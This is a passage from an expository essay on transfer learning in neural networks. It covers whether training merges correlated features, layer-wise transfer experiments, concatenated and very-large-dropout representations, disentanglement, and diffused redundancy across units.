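The claim about the readout follows from arithmetic, provided the layer contains only the sum. Experiments are needed to determine whether training merged the parts, how often new tasks need one part alone, and how difficult relearning is. If the new task were to recognise buses, which have both parts, the merged detector would work as well as two separate ones, with one weight to learn instead of two.

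A partial merger leaves the missing feature recoverable but slow to learn. Suppose one hidden unit carries the sum of wheels and windows, and another carries their difference at a tenth of the strength. A readout can still recover the wheels exactly by giving the difference unit ten times as much weight as the sum unit. But if the two parts vary independently and equally in the new photographs, the difference unit has a hundredth of the sum unit's variance, so gradient descent learns the difference 100 times as slowly as the sum.

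The argument also depends on the representation staying frozen. Full fine-tuning changes the hidden layers as well as the readout, so it can split the merged unit if the new photographs show wheels without windows. Freezing the representation is therefore a better test of what the network learned in its original training.

### Cutting a network between its layers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured transfer one layer at a time. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two tasks, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each task. They then copied the first few layers of the network for A, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. They compared the result with the original network for B, which had an accuracy of 62.5%.

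As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the network for B and trained new upper layers on B again. The copied layers had already supported good accuracy on B, so they had everything the task needed. Yet accuracy fell when they cut the network after layers 3 to 6, and it fell most after layers 4 and 5. They attribute this to co-adaptation, in which units in neighbouring layers adjust to one another during training. Training the new upper layers couldn't recover the same arrangement while the lower layers stayed fixed.

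Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly from A to B. After layers 3, 4 and 5, the loss also appeared in the control, so most of it came from co-adaptation. After layers 6 and 7, the control had almost recovered, and most of the loss came from features specialised for A.

Only the accuracy lost to specialisation could reflect merging, because the control reused the same features for the same task. But that loss may also occur because a specialised layer lacks features that task B needs, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which explanation is right. The random split was also a mild test because it gave the two tasks similar classes. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, so each task received six or seven of them. When the researchers put man-made objects in one task and natural ones in the other, the features transferred less well.

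Fine-tuning the copied layers removed these losses. Networks that started with layers from A and then trained fully on B were on average 1.6% more accurate than the network trained only on B. The fine-tuned control didn't have this advantage, so longer training can't explain it. Layers that were too specialised to work well when frozen could still be a better starting point than random weights.

### Why one training run stops collecting features

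A feature may be missing from a representation because it added nothing on the original task. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, make this precise. For a set of features $\Phi$, let $C^*(\Phi)$ be the lowest error that a linear readout can reach on the training distribution. Adding features can't raise this error, because the readout can give them zero weight:

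$$C^*(\Phi_1 \cup \Phi_2) \le C^*(\Phi_2).$$

If two training runs each find a representation with the lowest possible error, joining the two can't lower it further. In this sense, they contain equivalent information about the labels, but only on the training distribution. Suppose one run learns to recognise cars in street photographs by their wheels and another by their windows. If the parts always occur together, joining the representations doesn't lower the error on those photographs, but only the wheel representation is useful for recognising bicycles.

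A single training run is unlikely to produce detectors for both features, because once the network can predict the label from windows, adding wheels barely reduces the error. A penalty on large weights may even remove a wheel detector that has already formed. When Zhang and Bottou trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, such a penalty raised accuracy on that task from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they froze the representation and trained a new readout on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 29.2% with the penalty and 49.7% without it.

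To recover features that single runs leave out, researchers trained several networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then froze the networks, concatenated the outputs of their last hidden layers, and trained a linear readout on the combined features for each new task. One of these tasks used iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

| Frozen representation | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
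|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 93.1% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately, then joined | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

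Joining four separately trained networks improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.6 points on iNaturalist. Size can't explain this, because the wide network had four times as many parameters and transferred much less well. The architecture can't explain it either, because four networks trained together had the same structure but didn't produce the same improvement. One of those four learned nearly all the useful features. Linear classifiers on the separate parts had ImageNet accuracies of 74.3%, 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%.

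A single network can also hold more features than it learns in one training run. In another experiment, a small network learned to tell bird species apart and then had to distinguish five new species, given one labelled photograph of each. Its accuracy was 63.4%. Joining five such networks together raised accuracy to 67.0%, and a single network of the original size, trained to reproduce the outputs of all five, reached 71.0%.

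Some of the missing features seem to appear during training and then disappear. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots from one long run with large training steps. On the same bird task, the best snapshot reached 59.7%, while the five joined reached 72.6%. If the run had kept the features it learned, the last snapshot would have contained most of the earlier snapshots' features, and joining them would have helped much less.

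Joining networks also helped with self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without human labels, for instance by giving similar representations to altered versions of the same photograph. With one such method, SwAV, five joined ResNet-50s scored 49.1% on iNaturalist. One ResNet-50 scored 42.4%, and a single wide network with five times as many parameters as the joined ones scored 48.1%. The advantage was smaller for networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Three of these joined scored 47.2%, compared with 46.9% for a single network with slightly more parameters.

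SimSiam, another self-supervised method, was a counterexample. Four small networks trained together as one scored 64.4% on CIFAR-100, while four trained separately scored 63.1%. So one run can sometimes learn features as useful as those from several runs.

Joining networks also helped when the test data differed from the training data. In a tumour-recognition test, the training images came from three hospitals and the test images from another. Accuracy rose from 66.6% with one network to 75.0% with five and 76.5% with twenty. Deliberately searching for different features worked better than relying on different random seeds. Bonsai, a method that reweights the training images so that the features found so far become less useful, reached 78.2% after two rounds.

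Most of the benefit vanished when Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned the joined network as a whole. On iNaturalist, four joined networks scored 64.5%, barely more than the 64.2% for one. Fine-tuning the networks separately before joining them raised the score to 68.4%. Zhang and Bottou argue that a single round of fine-tuning discards features for the same reason the original training does. With the representations frozen, the scores for one network and four had differed by 8.6 points, so ordinary fine-tuning can hide a large difference between representations.

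### More features are not always separate features

Joining networks can supply a missing feature whether or not any of them learned the features separately. If one run learned only wheels and another only windows, the joined layer contains both separately. If one run learned $2a + b$ and another $a + 2b$, where $a$ is wheels and $b$ is windows, each run merged the two features, but a readout on the joined layer can recover both. If every run learned $a + b$, joining any number of them would not help with bicycles. The gains above are therefore good evidence that single runs leave out useful information, but they don't show that the lost information was half of a merged pair.

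*Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, clarifies the difference between having more features and having separate ones. Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned a single pretrained network while switching off a random 90% of the units in its last hidden layer at each training step. Suppose one unit detects wheels, another detects windows, and either is enough to predict the label. When the wheel unit is on, the window unit is off in half the steps with 50% dropout but in nine tenths of them with 90% dropout, so at the higher rate the readout usually has to predict the label from wheels alone.

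Dropout was already a remedy for co-adaptation, and *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) had used a rate of 50% to fine-tune pretrained networks. This reduced one network's errors from about 118 to about 92. Zhang and Bottou used a much higher rate and tested it under distribution shift. Each of their four image collections was divided into four kinds of image, such as sketches and photographs. They fine-tuned on three kinds and tested on the fourth.

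With a ResNet-50, very large dropout raised the average accuracy from 72.0% to 74.0%. Combining several networks or snapshots fine-tuned without dropout reached at most 72.9%. A dropout rate of 50% gave 73.3%, so going beyond that rate added only about a third of the improvement. With a vision transformer, very large dropout raised the average accuracy from 70.5% to 71.4%, and one of the four collections showed no improvement.

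The effect of dropout depended on what the pretrained network already contained. When Zhang and Bottou trained a network from random weights, the best dropout rate was about zero. Using 90% dropout during fine-tuning added 0.6 points for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in the standard way, and 2.0 points for one pretrained on more heavily altered images. They conclude that fine-tuning can use features already in the network but can't create new ones. They also argue that the method could considerably improve foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. This is still a prediction, and the gain was smaller for their transformer, even though it had twelve times as many parameters as the ResNet-50.

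The regression with A and B shows why this method doesn't necessarily separate features. For a linear readout, dropout has the same effect on average as a penalty on large weights. At a rate of 90%, the penalty is nine times the sum of the squared weights if both inputs have variance 1. With this penalty, the weights are 0.094 on A and 0.072 on B. Their small size doesn't matter to a classifier that uses only the sign of the result. But B, which should have no weight, has about three quarters as much as A.

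This kind of readout uses more features by mixing correlated ones. That helps if A is sometimes missing from the new data, the situation Zhang and Bottou use to motivate their method. It hurts if B is still present but no longer related to the answer. Their average gains suggest that the benefit outweighed the harm in the four collections they tested, but a task that requires wheels while windows vary independently could give the opposite result.

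### Disentangled representations and new tasks

Research on disentangled representations tests more directly whether separate features transfer better. Unsupervised training can't guarantee a disentangled representation, but networks' disentanglement scores vary widely, so researchers can compare how high-scoring and low-scoring networks perform on new tasks.

The most favourable result comes from *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues, 2019), which trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the representations of 360 unsupervised models. The tasks resembled Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the picture that completes a pattern. Networks given more disentangled representations learned faster from fewer examples. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble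 and colleagues, 2021) used a million simulated images and more than 1,800 real photographs of the same setup, and found that disentanglement was a good predictor of performance on later tasks under distribution shift.

Locatello and colleagues had found no such benefit in their large comparison of variational autoencoders, where greater disentanglement didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. This may be because their tasks were to read the value of each known feature from the representation, and a readout trained with a label for every feature can often separate mixed features. To solve a pattern puzzle, the network has to work out which feature matters and compare it across several pictures, which could be easier if each feature has its own coordinate.

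The favourable results are also correlations between networks. A network with a high disentanglement score may have kept more information about every feature, which would help with new tasks whether or not the features were separate. One way to test this would be to rotate the hidden layer of a disentangled network, which mixes the features without losing information, and train the same kind of readout on the original and rotated layers.

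The rotation wouldn't affect an ordinary linear readout, even one with a penalty on the squared weights, but it could greatly affect a readout trained to use few units. If a new task depends on one feature out of a thousand, such a readout can find the right unit from relatively few examples, but after a rotation it may need hundreds of units. So separate units are most likely to help when labelled examples are scarce and the new task needs few features. Even then, they don't ensure success on new combinations, as the decoder's failure to draw squares on the right showed.

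### Transferring only part of a layer

If transfer required a dedicated unit for each feature, removing most of the units should greatly reduce accuracy on new tasks. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* by training linear probes on random subsets of the units in a pretrained network's last hidden layer. The table shows the share of units they could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy on a new task.

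| Network pretrained on ImageNet | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer (ViT S-16) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Results varied little between equal-sized random subsets of units, so the useful information was spread across many units. Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy. This redundancy decreased when they made the layer narrower and retrained the network.

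If every feature had exactly one unit, a random tenth of the layer would miss about 90% of the features. Dedicated units could still pass the test if there were many copies of each. With about 22 copies of a unit, a random tenth would have a 90% chance of including at least one. Mixed units pass more easily, because 200 different weighted sums of 200 features are usually enough to recover them all. In line with this, a large enough random subset transferred about as well as the same number of leading principal components, which are themselves mixtures.

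Nanda (2024), in *Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning*, argues that these findings challenge the belief that individual neurons learn separate, meaningful concepts. The findings count against the idea that useful transfer depends on having one unit per feature. But a layer can spread features over many units without merging them. Training that reduced the correlations between units didn't change the redundancy much, which is unsurprising because uncorrelated units can still be mixtures of features.

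The differences between tasks are more relevant to merging. A ResNet-50 could lose 90% of its units and still do well on pets, but it could lose only 20% and still do well on flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units, which fits the 102 kinds of flower and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. But the network could lose as many units on the pet task, which has 37 classes, as on CIFAR-10, which has ten. Another possible reason is that ImageNet contains many breeds of cat and dog, so the original training had already made these distinctions prominent. If telling flowers apart depends on differences that ImageNet training left weak, a random subset of units would lose those differences first.

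Average accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. Nanda and colleagues warn that using fewer units can widen the gap in accuracy between classes. A subset of units that is enough to recognize cars and buses could therefore lack the wheel information needed for bicycles, and average accuracy would barely drop on a task where most of the images are cars.

Transferring selected parts of a network might work better than transferring random ones. In *Exploring Underlying Features in Hidden Layers of Neural Network*, Tirumala and Whalley (2025) propose extracting groups of important weights, which they call knowledge components, and copying only those into a new network. They find the groups with principal component analysis and factor analysis, a related method that explains correlated measurements by a few shared causes. Their experiments use Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four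 measurements each, and several modified versions of it.

The paper reports classification accuracy and plots of the extracted components, but leaves tests of transfer to future work. The classification results also raise doubts about the training. When Tirumala and Whalley added a fifth measurement that correlated with the other four, a three-layer network was 28.9% accurate, below the one third expected from guessing among three equally common species. A network could have ignored the extra measurement, so the low accuracy looks more like failed training than an effect of correlated features.

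Principal component analysis is also a problematic method here, because it could easily put the weights for wheels and windows in the same component. To support the proposal, an experiment would have to copy the chosen components into a new network, compare them with an equal number of randomly chosen weights, and use a task that needs one of the correlated features without the other.
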